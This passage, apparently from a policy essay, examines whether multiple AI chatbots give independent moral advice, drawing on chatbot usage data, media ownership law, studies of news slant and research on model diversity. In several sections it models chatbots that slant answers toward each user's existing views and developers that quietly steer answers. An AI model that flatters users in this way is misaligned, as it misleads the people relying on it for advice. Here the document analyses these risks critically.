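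Institutions may use a different mix of AI providers. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, cites a survey that gives Anthropic about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,100. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

### How many chatbots one person uses

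Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 86% of American chatbot app users used one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. An app counted only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. An earlier Apptopia chart, which counted an app after a single use, showed more people with several apps. Nolan's February article, which says one in five AI users had more than one app, may have taken its figure from that chart.

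Surveys give higher numbers. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults in March which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT led with 31%, followed by Gemini (21%), Microsoft Copilot (11%), Meta AI (8%), Grok (5%) and Claude (3%). Perplexity, Character.AI and DeepSeek had 1–2% each. These shares add up to 83%. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% had used at least one service, so the average user had used about 1.7 services.

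*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February. It found that 49% used chatbots, 44% used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini. The survey asked only half the sample about each brand except ChatGPT, so the answers don't show how many people use three or more. Adding up the brands still gives a fair estimate of the average, about 2.4 brands per user, because the halves were random.

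| Source | What counts as using a chatbot | Average per user |
|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | Opening its phone app five times in a month | 1.2 |
| Ipsos | Using it in the past week | 1.7 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | "Ever" using it | 2.4 |

These figures are compatible because many people have tried a second chatbot, but far fewer use one regularly. Apptopia also counts only phone apps, so if a person has ChatGPT on her phone and Copilot on her office computer, Apptopia would count one chatbot and Ipsos would count two.

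Young chatbot users don't seem to use more brands than older users. Based on the age breakdown in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), users under 30 average about 2.2 brands and older users about 2.4, although young adults are much more likely to use chatbots at all.

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) concludes that people switch between chatbots by task. In its survey, 70% used ChatGPT and 60% used Gemini for learning and self-improvement. If both figures describe the same group, at least 30% used both for that purpose. This suggests that many people use two chatbots for the same kind of task, but it doesn't show that they compare answers, since someone might ask ChatGPT about Spanish verbs in May and Gemini about guitar chords in June.

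*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic published by the OECD, found that people who use a less popular chatbot almost always use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well. Most ChatGPT users can't also be using a less popular chatbot, because Apptopia found too few people with several apps.

None of these sources measured how many chatbots people consult about a moral question. The number is probably lower than the total they use, because they may use a second chatbot for something else. According to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026), programming makes up a larger share of activity on Claude and Gemini than on ChatGPT. The woman with the frail father might write code with Claude but discuss her father only with ChatGPT. But people may seek a second opinion more often when a decision is important.

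### Different brands, same model

Some people who use two chatbots get answers from only one developer's model. Momentic notes that Copilot uses models from OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own, and that Perplexity passes questions to other companies' models.

Based on the Ipsos poll, the index is roughly 2,360 if the nine services count as separate companies and roughly 3,350 if Copilot counts as part of OpenAI. The true figure lies in between, because Copilot doesn't always use an OpenAI model.

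Phone assistants may add to the overlap. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind a new version of Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. An iPhone owner who asks Siri and then Gemini could therefore get both answers from closely related models.

### Advisers that people don't choose

Many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone or search engine. PYMNTS found that 73% of Android users with a dedicated AI platform used Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone users. It attributes the gap to default placement. Google makes both Android and Gemini. Android and iPhone users may differ in other ways, so the default may not explain the whole gap. Similarweb notes that visits to Gemini rose sharply from September 2025, when Google was building it further into search.

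Search engines also show AI answers to people who don't use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read AI summaries above search results, more than the 49% who use chatbots. Someone who searches for "do I have to look after my father" may get AI advice without asking for it, most likely from Google.

Courts and regulators have begun to act on defaults. In the US government's case over Google's search monopoly, a Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company was paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. That September, the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini but still let it pay for placement. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special status in search that lets the regulator impose rules of conduct. The decision covered Google's AI summaries but left out the Gemini assistant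 for now.

### Shared investors and suppliers

The leading developers also depend on a few large technology companies for money, chips and cloud computing. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had received shares of revenue or equity, some rights to be consulted, and access to sensitive business and technical information. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for rivals to get computing power, but didn't conclude that the deals were illegal.

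In April 2024, the CMA described a wider network of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. But when it examined individual deals, it found no grounds to investigate them as mergers. It decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

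In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft therefore has a financial interest in both ChatGPT and Claude, and Google has one in both Gemini and Claude. Those three chatbots received 93% of the web visits that Momentic counted, but the concentration index treats them as fully independent.

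This is weaker evidence of shared moral views than common training text or distillation. The authorities were studying competition, not what chatbots say about ethics, and a minority investor may have no say in how a developer trains its model. Running on the same chips doesn't make two models alike. But a developer may hesitate to offend a company that supplies its computing, and the cost of computing limits how many developers can compete. Broadcasting laws have often limited what one owner may hold, partly because of similar worries.

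### Signs of competition

ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 73.1% in October 2025 to 54.7% in April 2026, and the index for the seven assistants fell from about 5,580 to 3,840. The index has since risen slightly, to 3,968.

ChatGPT lost share mostly to two rivals. Gemini's share rose from 14.0% to 24.7% over the year to October, and Claude's from 2.3% to 11.7%. The other four assistants together fell from 10.5% to 6.9%. The market has moved from one very large adviser towards three, and the small ones, which might differ most, have lost share. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, has only 1% of US visits, for instance, compared with 32% in Russia.

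Open models make it easier for new advisers to enter the market. DeepSeek's leading open model costs about a third as much per word of output as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Open models also limit a developer's power over companies that build on its model, because the developer can't take back copies those companies already have. But new advisers add few independent views if they all start from the same model, and most recent adaptations of open models started from Qwen.

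Users sometimes leave an AI service for ethical reasons. According to PYMNTS, many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart the same month, after Anthropic publicly declined a similar contract. Visits to Claude's website more than doubled between February and March, though other causes may have contributed. This supports the idea that the threat of losing users can restrain developers, but moral steering would rarely get as much news coverage as these contracts did.

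People who try a second chatbot don't usually leave the first. Apptopia compared how much time people spent with their original chatbot in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one, for four combinations of apps. In three of them, people spent more time with the original afterwards. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time with ChatGPT. There was no comparison group, and people may download a second chatbot when they are using AI more in general.

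Switching chatbots is also harder for personal advice than for a factual question. Over several months, the daughter has told one chatbot about her father's falls, her brother's excuses and the promise she made. To get an equally informed second opinion, she would have to explain all of it again, and she might leave out details that the first chatbot had led her to think were unimportant.

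## What media ownership rules show about owners and viewpoints

Governments have limited who can own newspapers and broadcasters for more than 80 years to keep public opinion diverse. These limits are based on the assumption that separate owners will supply different viewpoints. The case for several AI advisers rests on the same assumption about separate developers. News is a long-running test of this idea, and economists have measured some of the results.

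### Why governments count owners

In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers. The agency's by-laws barred members from passing its stories to non-members and let them make it hard for local competitors to join. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the constitutional protection of the press assumes that the public needs "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources".

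The ruling opened the agency to more newspapers. That made it easier for a city to support two papers, but it also let both print the same agency stories. It may therefore have preserved some separate owners while making their news more alike.

Broadcasters need licences, so the government could limit how many stations one company owned. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the first limit for television in 1941, at three stations. It raised the number several times, and in 1985 it also capped the share of American households that one owner's stations could reach. The cap rose from 25% to 35% in 1996 and, after a dispute with Congress, to 39% in 2004. For stations on UHF frequencies, which once had weaker signals, the FCC counts only half the households, so an owner with only UHF stations could reach as many as 78%.

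Other rules applied locally, including one that barred the owner of a daily newspaper from also owning a broadcast station in the same area. The FCC dropped that rule in 2017, arguing that cable and the internet had made it unnecessary. A lower court objected that the agency hadn't properly examined the effect on ownership by women and minorities. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC, holding that the agency had made a reasonable prediction from the evidence it had and had no general duty to commission its own studies. The Court didn't decide whether common ownership narrows the range of viewpoints.

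Congress requires the FCC to review most of these rules every four years so that they don't survive "simply through inertia", a phrase the Eighth Circuit quoted from the *Prometheus* judgment. In 2025 that appeals court threw out a rule against owning two of the four top-rated television stations in an area, but a company still can't own more than two stations in the same area.

### The end of the American national cap

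In August 2026 the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the 39% cap as well. According to the Federal Register (2026), the repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027, and the agency will then judge large mergers case by case.

The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the order from three weeks before the vote, explains why the agency thought the national ownership cap did not promote viewpoint diversity. People watch the stations where they live. If a national chain buys a Denver station and owns no others there, Denver viewers still have the same number of station owners to choose from. In the draft, the agency measures viewpoint diversity by the number of voices in a local market, "not by any particular mix or composition of viewpoints".

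This argument is right about the individual viewer but misses a risk to the country. Suppose ten cities have three stations each, and either 30 companies own one station apiece or three companies each own a station in every city. Every viewer has three owners to choose from in both cases. Suppose also that each company independently has a 10% chance of promoting some cause in its news. With three companies, there is a 27% chance that at least a third of the country's stations will promote a cause (1 − 0.9³). With 30 companies, the chance is less than 0.1%.

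The same is true of AI advisers. Each person could consult three chatbots whether or not everyone used the same three, but if everyone did, a slanted developer could influence a whole society at once. That matters more when a society is settling its long-term values than when a daughter is deciding about a job.

Courts may overturn the repeal. Gomez (2026) argues in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that Congress wrote the 39% figure into law and only Congress can change it. In November a group of unions and nonprofit organisations asked a federal appeals court to suspend the repeal (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Trade groups for pay-television companies have brought similar challenges in another court (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). Those companies pay stations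 for the right to carry their programmes and expect larger chains to charge more, so not everyone who defends the cap is mainly worried about viewpoints.

The first big merger above the cap is also in court. In March 2026 the FCC waived the limit to let Nexstar buy a rival station owner, Tegna. A federal judge blocked the merger in April while a lawsuit by several states and the satellite company DirecTV proceeds. Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date* reports that the trial is set for early July 2027.

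### Judging each merger in Britain and Europe

The United Kingdom relies more on judging individual deals. A minister can intervene in a media merger on public interest grounds and ask the communications regulator, Ofcom, for advice. The minister can then order a longer investigation and may block the deal or attach conditions.

When a deal could affect the accuracy of news, Ofcom asks whether the new owner would have both the incentive and the ability to influence what the outlet publishes. It looks at who would control the outlet, how the buyer has treated other publications, and what safeguards the parties have set up. In 2019 it examined investors who had bought stakes in the companies behind the *Evening Standard* and the *Independent*. It thought they might have some incentive and ability to interfere, but other strong shareholders limited their power and neither publication's content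 seemed to have changed, so it advised against a longer investigation. In 2021 Ofcom advised that News Corp's commercial interests made it unlikely to harm the accuracy of *The Times* if the government released the company from old promises about the paper's independence.

Ofcom's hardest recent case was a 2023 bid for the *Telegraph* by a fund that relied heavily on money from Abu Dhabi. While the government was considering the bid, Parliament passed a law against foreign states controlling British newspapers, and the bid failed. *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the German publisher bought the paper in June 2026. A larger test began on 4 November, when the culture secretary intervened in Sky's $2.1 billion purchase of its rival ITV's broadcasting and streaming business. Telecompaper's *Sky, ITV merger referred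 for public interest, competition investigation* lists free expression of opinion and a sufficient plurality of views among the grounds for intervening.

The European Union has tried to make every member state ask similar questions. Article 22 of its Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires national rules for assessing how a merger would affect media pluralism and editorial independence, separately from its effect on prices and competition. CMPF, a research centre in Florence, found that only four of the 27 member states had rules for such a separate assessment in 2025. Another 16 judged media mergers on economic grounds alone, and the remaining seven had special procedures only for broadcasting and video.

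Two cases from 2026 illustrate the gaps. In April the European Board for Media Services, made up of national regulators, published its first opinion on a merger. It objected to the sale of the Swiss company Ringier's Hungarian business to Indamedia, which many people regard as close to the government then in power, but the Board can only advise. In the second case, the Belgian publisher Rossel bought its competitor IPM and gained full or joint control of every French-language printed daily in the country. The Board expressed concern but gave no formal opinion because it considered the matter essentially national. Belgium had no procedure like the one Article 22 requires, and its competition authority approved the deal with light conditions.

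CMPF's *Media Pluralism Monitor* scores the risks to pluralism in each country using 20 indicators built from about 200 variables. A higher score means more risk, and the EU average in the 2026 edition was 49%. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, reports that Sweden had the lowest score, 26%, followed by Germany at 30%. Across Europe, the two indicators with the highest risk were concentration among media companies and concentration among the digital platforms that distribute their work.

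The Monitor measures conditions that might threaten diversity, not how much views differ between outlets. Legislators have mostly assumed that the two are linked, but in 2009 the media scholars Alison Harcourt and Robert Picard wrote that nobody had ever established this.

### Why rivals may all offer the same thing

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner used the example of radio to explain why more owners might not mean more variety. Suppose that of 100 people, 70 will listen only to comedy, 21 only to news and 9 only to opera. Stations earn money in proportion to their audience, and those that offer the same kind of programme split its listeners equally.

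With three rival stations, all three broadcast comedy. Each gets 23.3 listeners, and one that switched to news would get only 21. A fourth station would broadcast news, because comedy would get it just 17.5 listeners. The tenth station is the first to broadcast opera, which gets it 9 listeners. It would get only 8.75 as the eighth comedy station or 7 as the third news station.

| Who owns the stations | Comedy | News | Opera | Listeners served |
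|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | 3 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Four rivals | 3 | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| Nine rivals | 7 | 2 | 0 | 91 |
| Ten rivals | 7 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| One owner of three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

A monopolist with three stations gains nothing by competing with itself, so it broadcasts a different kind of programme on each. It serves everyone with those three stations, while competing owners need ten to do the same.

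The result depends on how picky listeners are. In 1977 Jack Beebe showed that a monopolist may offer less variety if people will accept a second choice. If the fans of news and opera would accept comedy, the monopolist could reach all 100 people with one comedy station and save the cost of the other two.

Steiner's model is also about kinds of programme, not opinions. The owner of all three stations could give the news, the jokes and the opera introductions the same political slant. Similarly, an AI company could offer chatty, scholarly and religious advisers but train the same attitude to family duty into all three. But competing developers might all pursue the largest group of users, who may want reassurance, and leave the rest without an adviser that suits them.

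### Slanting towards the audience

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer applied similar reasoning to opinions in *The Market for News* (2005). In their model, readers dislike slanted reporting but also dislike news that contradicts what they already believe. The most appealing report is therefore a compromise:

report = (1 − w) × evidence + w × readers' belief

Here w measures how much readers want confirmation compared with accuracy. Suppose the evidence puts the value of a new railway at 60 out of 100, all readers expect 40, and w is one half. A monopoly newspaper prints 50. A second newspaper competing for the same readers also prints 50. Competition lowers the price of the papers but does not reduce their slant.

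Now suppose readers' expectations are spread evenly from 30 to 70. A monopolist that wanted to sell to everybody would aim at the middle reader, who expects 50, and print 55. Two competing papers would move apart, because similar papers have to undercut each other's prices. In the model, they aim at imaginary readers who expect 20 and 80, more extreme than any real ones, and print 40 and 70.

With competition, someone who reads only one newspaper ends up further from the evidence than they would under a monopoly. A reader who averages both papers gets 55 again, and one who also knows how each paper slants could work out the true figure. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore thought diverse media would mainly help conscientious readers who compare sources. Most chatbot users seem to rely on one chatbot, so they would not be in that group.

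In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro looked for this kind of slant in 433 American daily newspapers. They found the phrases that most clearly separated Republicans from Democrats in the 2005 record of Congress, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same tax on inheritances. They then counted those phrases in each newspaper's news pages. A newspaper got a more right-wing score if its language was closer to that of Republican members of Congress.

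Readers preferred newspapers that matched their politics, and the papers' slant was on average close to what would have earned the most profit. Readers' politics accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less. Papers with the same owner had similar slants largely because companies tend to buy papers in the same parts of the country, where readers have similar politics.

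Competition can still increase diversity when readers disagree. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied American newspapers in 1924, when many cities had several papers and most papers declared a party allegiance. Papers often chose the party that their local competitor had not. The economists estimated in 2014 that competition had made the press more ideologically diverse, though less diverse than would have been best for readers.

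### What happened when owners changed

Comparing outlets before and after a sale tests more directly whether owners matter. In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel used a 1996 law that let companies own more radio stations in one market, with higher limits in larger markets. They compared American markets in 1993 and 1997. Where ownership became more concentrated, fewer new stations opened, but the number of formats, such as country or news and talk, rose relative to the number of stations. They also found some evidence that the total number of formats rose.

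This is roughly what Steiner's model predicts, but counting formats may exaggerate the gain in variety. In a 2010 study, Andrew Sweeting examined the songs that music stations actually played. Companies that bought a competing station made its playlist less like their existing station's but more like those of other companies' stations, so listeners got no more variety overall.

Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn studied opinions more directly in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (2009). They collected more than 1,600 editorials in which 25 leading American newspapers took a side on Supreme Court cases between 1988 and 2004. Because the justices had voted on the same cases, Ho and Quinn could place newspapers and justices on a common scale. They then followed the newspapers involved in five large mergers and acquisitions. Some pairs moved closer together, some moved apart and some barely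 changed. Five cases are too few to estimate an average effect, but they show that a merger doesn't always make two papers agree.

The strongest evidence that an owner can change the news comes from local television. In 2017 Sinclair, a large chain known for its conservative commentary, bought a group of stations from Bonten Media. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain used transcripts from more than 700 stations to compare how coverage changed at the stations Sinclair bought and at others in the same cities. Coverage of national politics at the Sinclair stations rose by about a quarter, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. Their language, scored with a method much like Gentzkow and Shapiro's, moved to the right by about one standard deviation of the differences between stations.

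Viewers hadn't asked for this change, and the stations lost a small part of their audience after the sale. Local viewers' tastes also affected competing stations. Sinclair was apparently willing to accept slightly fewer viewers, though it may have made the change partly to save money, since a chain can produce one report on Washington and broadcast it on all its stations.

Later studies found similar effects. Nicola Mastrorocco and Arianna Ornaghi found that stations Sinclair bought ran fewer stories about local crime, and that police in those stations' areas then solved a smaller share of violent crimes. In France, Julia Cagé and colleagues studied the guests on television and radio programmes from 2002 to 2020. After the industrialist Vincent Bolloré took control of a group of channels in 2015, the radical right got a larger share of their airtime. The researchers also found that presenters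 mostly followed their channel's line.

European institutions share the concern about owners like these but have been reluctant to act on it. A Council of Europe committee report by Grippo (2026) describes growing editorial control by political and economic interests. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complains that the European Commission has treated ownership limits as a threat to the free market in media services.

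### Why the findings conflict

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. A company can add a jazz station to its country station without adding a political view, so Berry and Waldfogel's result is compatible with Martin and McCrain's. Similarly, a newspaper's editorials on court cases may stay the same while its news pages change, or the reverse.

The difference between the typical owner and the exceptional one matters more. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared many newspaper chains, most of which probably cared more about profit than about any cause. Suppose one owner in ten shifts its papers' slant by one standard deviation and the other nine have no effect. If all ten own equally many papers, owners account for only about 9% of the variation in slant (0.1 × 0.9 × 1²), less than half as much as readers do. The average effect can therefore look reassuringly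 small even when one owner has a large effect on everyone who relies on its papers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro studied newspapers from a single year, so they could not tell whether an owner had changed a paper's views or bought one that already agreed with it. Comparing outlets before and after a sale avoids this problem, but it covers only owners who were buying outlets. Researchers studied Sinclair and Bolloré because people already suspected them of interfering, so their effects are probably larger than most owners'.

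The most plausible reading is that the audience usually determines an outlet's slant, but an owner with a strong agenda can impose a different one without losing much of the audience. If so, having many owners mainly protects against the occasional owner with such an agenda. It won't reliably produce a wide range of views otherwise, because owners who all want the same audience may tell it the same things.

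### From news outlets to AI advisers

The lesson about exceptional owners probably applies more strongly to AI. Sinclair had to change its stations' output through managers, producers and presenters, some of whom could object or leave. An AI developer can change its chatbot's answers for every user by retraining it or editing its standing instructions, as the record of xAI's Grok suggests. If most television viewers kept watching after a noticeable change in the news, the risk of losing users may do little to deter a developer from making a subtle change.

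Ofcom's question about incentive and ability also applies better to AI advisers than the FCC's count of voices. Asking who could alter the answers would reveal that three apps running on one model have a single developer behind them, whereas counting brands would treat them as three voices. But Ofcom's test depends on an owner having a motive, so it would not detect a bias that no developer intended, such as the leniency towards disloyalty that researchers have found across several companies' models.

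Researchers could detect Sinclair's slant because its broadcasts were public. They had transcripts from its stations and from competitors in the same cities, and everyone in a city saw the same programme. A chatbot's answers are private and differ from person to person. Testers can ask it thousands of questions, but they may not reproduce what it tells one user after months of conversation about her father. A slant that appeared only with certain users could go unnoticed by both testers and users, since they would have no public record to compare it with.

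Personal answers also remove one reason for competitors to differ. A newspaper has to print the same page for all its readers, so in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model two papers divide the readers between them and slant in opposite directions. A chatbot can slant towards each user separately. Suppose the question is how heavily the daughter's duty should weigh, with evidence at 60 and w at one half as before. A chatbot that slants its answers to please each user tells the daughter 50 if she starts at 40, and tells her brother 70 if he starts at 80. A rival chatbot that slants by the same rule also tells her 50 and him 70.

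| | First source | Second source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two newspapers, any reader | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Two chatbots, daughter | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two chatbots, brother | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Reading two newspapers at least shows her that the question is disputed, whereas two chatbots that accommodate her views agree with each other. She can't tell that they have given her brother a different answer. She and her brother might learn more by comparing the answers they got than either would by consulting a third chatbot. Newspapers' other reason to take different positions, avoiding a price war, is also weaker for chatbots, because most people use them for free.

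A developer could instead train its chatbot to give each user the strongest case against their own views, which no newspaper could do for individual readers. But neither Steiner's model nor Mullainathan and Shleifer's gives much reason to expect competition to force developers to do this.

Newspapers with different owners have long printed the same reports from the Associated Press or Reuters, so they repeat any mistakes in those reports, however fiercely their owners compete. Online publishing has made copying faster. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud traced a year of French online news and found that a quarter of the stories were reproduced by another outlet within four minutes. Two chatbots can also repeat the same mistakes if they learned from the same web pages, or if one learned from the other's answers.

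The comparison understates the problem with AI in some ways. A news agency supplies mostly facts, and a newspaper's editors decide which to print and write the opinion columns. Training text and distillation can pass on both facts and judgements about what deserves a mention. Newspapers also usually credit the agency, so a careful reader who sees the same story in two papers knows it has one source. The daughter can't tell from two chatbots' replies that both learned what to say about ageing parents from the same place.

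## Attempts to build advisers that differ

Some researchers have tried to make models independent of each other by changing their data or training. Most of this work is theoretical or uses very small models, and none of it seems to have produced a panel of moral advisers yet.

### What one dataset can provide

Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several predictors that are rarely all wrong about the same case, an event they call conjunctive error. Each predictor must also be accurate by itself, so the developer can't get variety just by including bad ones.

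Suppose one round of training has probability q of producing a predictor that gets a particular case wrong. If k predictors each learn from a separate dataset, the probability that they all get it wrong is qᵏ. With q = 10%, that is 0.1% for three predictors, compared with 10% for three copies of one predictor.

The main guarantee is for predictors that share a dataset. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a developer can train on the same data several times and get different predictors. Cohen and colleagues show that this helps if the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same random choices but a new dataset, it gives the same answer to any given case with probability at least 1 − ρ. The answer then depends mostly on the random choices, and new choices work almost like new data. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of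 possible datasets,

probability that all k predictors are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, the limit for three predictors is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. With q = 45%, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee. Replicable training needs far more data than ordinary training, so Cohen and colleagues think separate datasets usually take fewer resources.

Their impossibility result is about cases missing from the training data. Suppose one training example in 1,000 concerns a daughter whose frail father abused her as a child. A dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and every predictor trained on it may then give a daughter in that position the standard answer about family duty. Training more predictors on the same examples doesn't help. The developer needs about 4,600 examples to reduce the chance of missing such cases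 to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. In general, the data needed grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the risk of joint failure that the developer will accept.

A shared base model can cause the same problem. Suppose a fifth of base models have a blind spot that makes every adviser built on them wrong about some question, while advisers built on the rest answer it correctly. Three advisers built on one base model would all be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for three built on independently trained base models. Repeating only the training that follows the base model generally won't remove the blind spot.

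These theorems cover yes-or-no questions with known answers. Developers might use them to keep advisers from sharing the same factual mistakes, but if the examples lean toward one moral view, answers that share that lean would count as correct.

### Splitting the data among more models

Chatbots increasingly learn from text that other chatbots wrote. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, rare ideas tend to disappear and errors build up, which researchers call model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether having more models slows this collapse.

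The researchers divided about 800,000 word fragments of Wikipedia text equally among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. They pooled and shuffled this text, divided it among the copies again and repeated the process for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text the models hadn't trained on.

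Using four models gave the best average score over the ten rounds in both of the model families tested. A single model was ahead only if the researchers stopped after two or three rounds, depending on the family. Sixteen models started clearly worse, because each had only a sixteenth of the data, but they improved while the single model deteriorated. With models nearly three times as large, using sixteen gave the best results over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real text barely changed the best number of models.

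This worked only when the models differed. Two models trained on identical data still collapsed, and a pair from two different families did better than a pair from the same family. The initial disadvantage of splitting also disappeared when each model had its own subject. From the first round, two models, one trained and tested on Wikipedia and the other on a second collection of text, beat a single model trained and tested on both.

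A developer who compares models only on today's tests could therefore choose the arrangement that does worst later. That matters for a long reflection, during which many generations of models might learn from their predecessors. But Hodel and West measured text prediction, not moral judgement, and averaged scores without checking whether the models failed on the same passages. The best number of models also depended on model size and the number of rounds, so four is no guide to how many advisers a society needs.

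### A publicly funded adviser

Public money could support a model trained on different data, with no need to please the same customers. The best-documented example is Apertus, from a group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The group trained the first version from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes the model as the first leading one from a fully open, publicly funded academic consortium. The group publishes the model's training data, training methods and charter of principles.

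Its later training was much less independent. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report collecting example answers from models including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's open model. To teach the larger version which answers people would prefer, they gathered replies from 24 models and used a Qwen model to score them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. They then used another Qwen model to evaluate new answers from both versions.

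For the smaller version, a Qwen model also suggested how each answer could follow the Apertus charter more closely. The researchers had tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers, and that version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4% when Qwen was the critic. They chose Qwen because the self-criticism version lost about 3% in mathematics. They left this stage out of the larger version because it seemed to damage the model's abilities, and later traced the damage to a configuration error.

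No published study seems to have compared Apertus's moral advice with that of commercial chatbots. There is reason to expect some resemblance, because its developers used Qwen to help decide what counted as a good answer, and Barmettler found no sign that openness affected models' positions on Swiss policy. *Apertus* lists learning the diverse preferences of Swiss people as future work, so the first version wasn't an attempt to represent them. The German model Teuken was more progressive than its rivals, so an adviser like it would add to a liberal lean instead of correcting it.

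### What training-data summaries reveal

Anyone can check where Apertus got its training material. For most commercial models, the main public source is a summary of the training data, which the European Union's AI Act has required for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to publish one.

The official form covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the form's main purpose is to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection. Completed summaries can still reveal some overlap between advisers' training data. Two summaries may name the same public dataset, and the synthetic data section has fields for the AI models that produced the data. If providers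 fill these in honestly, readers could learn that one adviser was trained on another's answers.

But the form leaves out much of what shapes moral advice. It has no section for the guidelines that human raters followed, or for how much each source influenced the finished model. A model that only graded answers, as Qwen did for Apertus, might not appear at all. Developers give the size of their data only in a few broad bands. According to Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries, this limits what any one summary can show. Even a highly rated summary can contain little information. Bria AI got high marks from Blankvoort and colleagues, but it reported using only licensed data, for which the form requires few details.

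Compliance has been slow. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade. Apertus's scored highest, and Microsoft's, which was sparse, scored lowest. They found none from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By the time enforcement began in August, several of these companies had published summaries, though some were very hard to find, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission doesn't plan to audit the summaries' contents itself but can act on complaints.

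Even a perfect list of sources couldn't replace testing the advisers' answers.

### How to audit a panel

An institution that wants to rely on several advisers could test them together first:

1. **Choose the questions.** They should resemble what the users will really ask and include both easy and disputed cases. Developers shouldn't see them beforehand. The auditor should ask each question several times, worded as if the user leaned each way, to reduce the effects of chance and flattery.
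2. **Choose a reference.** Without an answer key, the auditor needs some other standard, such as what people like the users conclude after hearing the best case on each side.
3. **State the baseline for independence.** Following Jo and colleagues, the auditor should say beforehand which causes of agreement won't count as shared error. One possible baseline is how far individual people make the same errors when they answer alone.
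4. **Measure lean and shared error separately.** Subtract each adviser's lean (its average error) before calculating the error correlation.
5. **Report the effective number of advisers** alongside the lean and the size of the errors, then repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines.

Suppose a charity wants to offer a panel of four AI advisers to people with frail parents. Advisers A, B and C are commercial chatbots from different developers, and D is a public model. For each of eight cases, every adviser rates from 0 to 100 how heavily family duty should weigh. The table shows their errors, which are their ratings minus the reference rating.

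| Case | A | B | C | D | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
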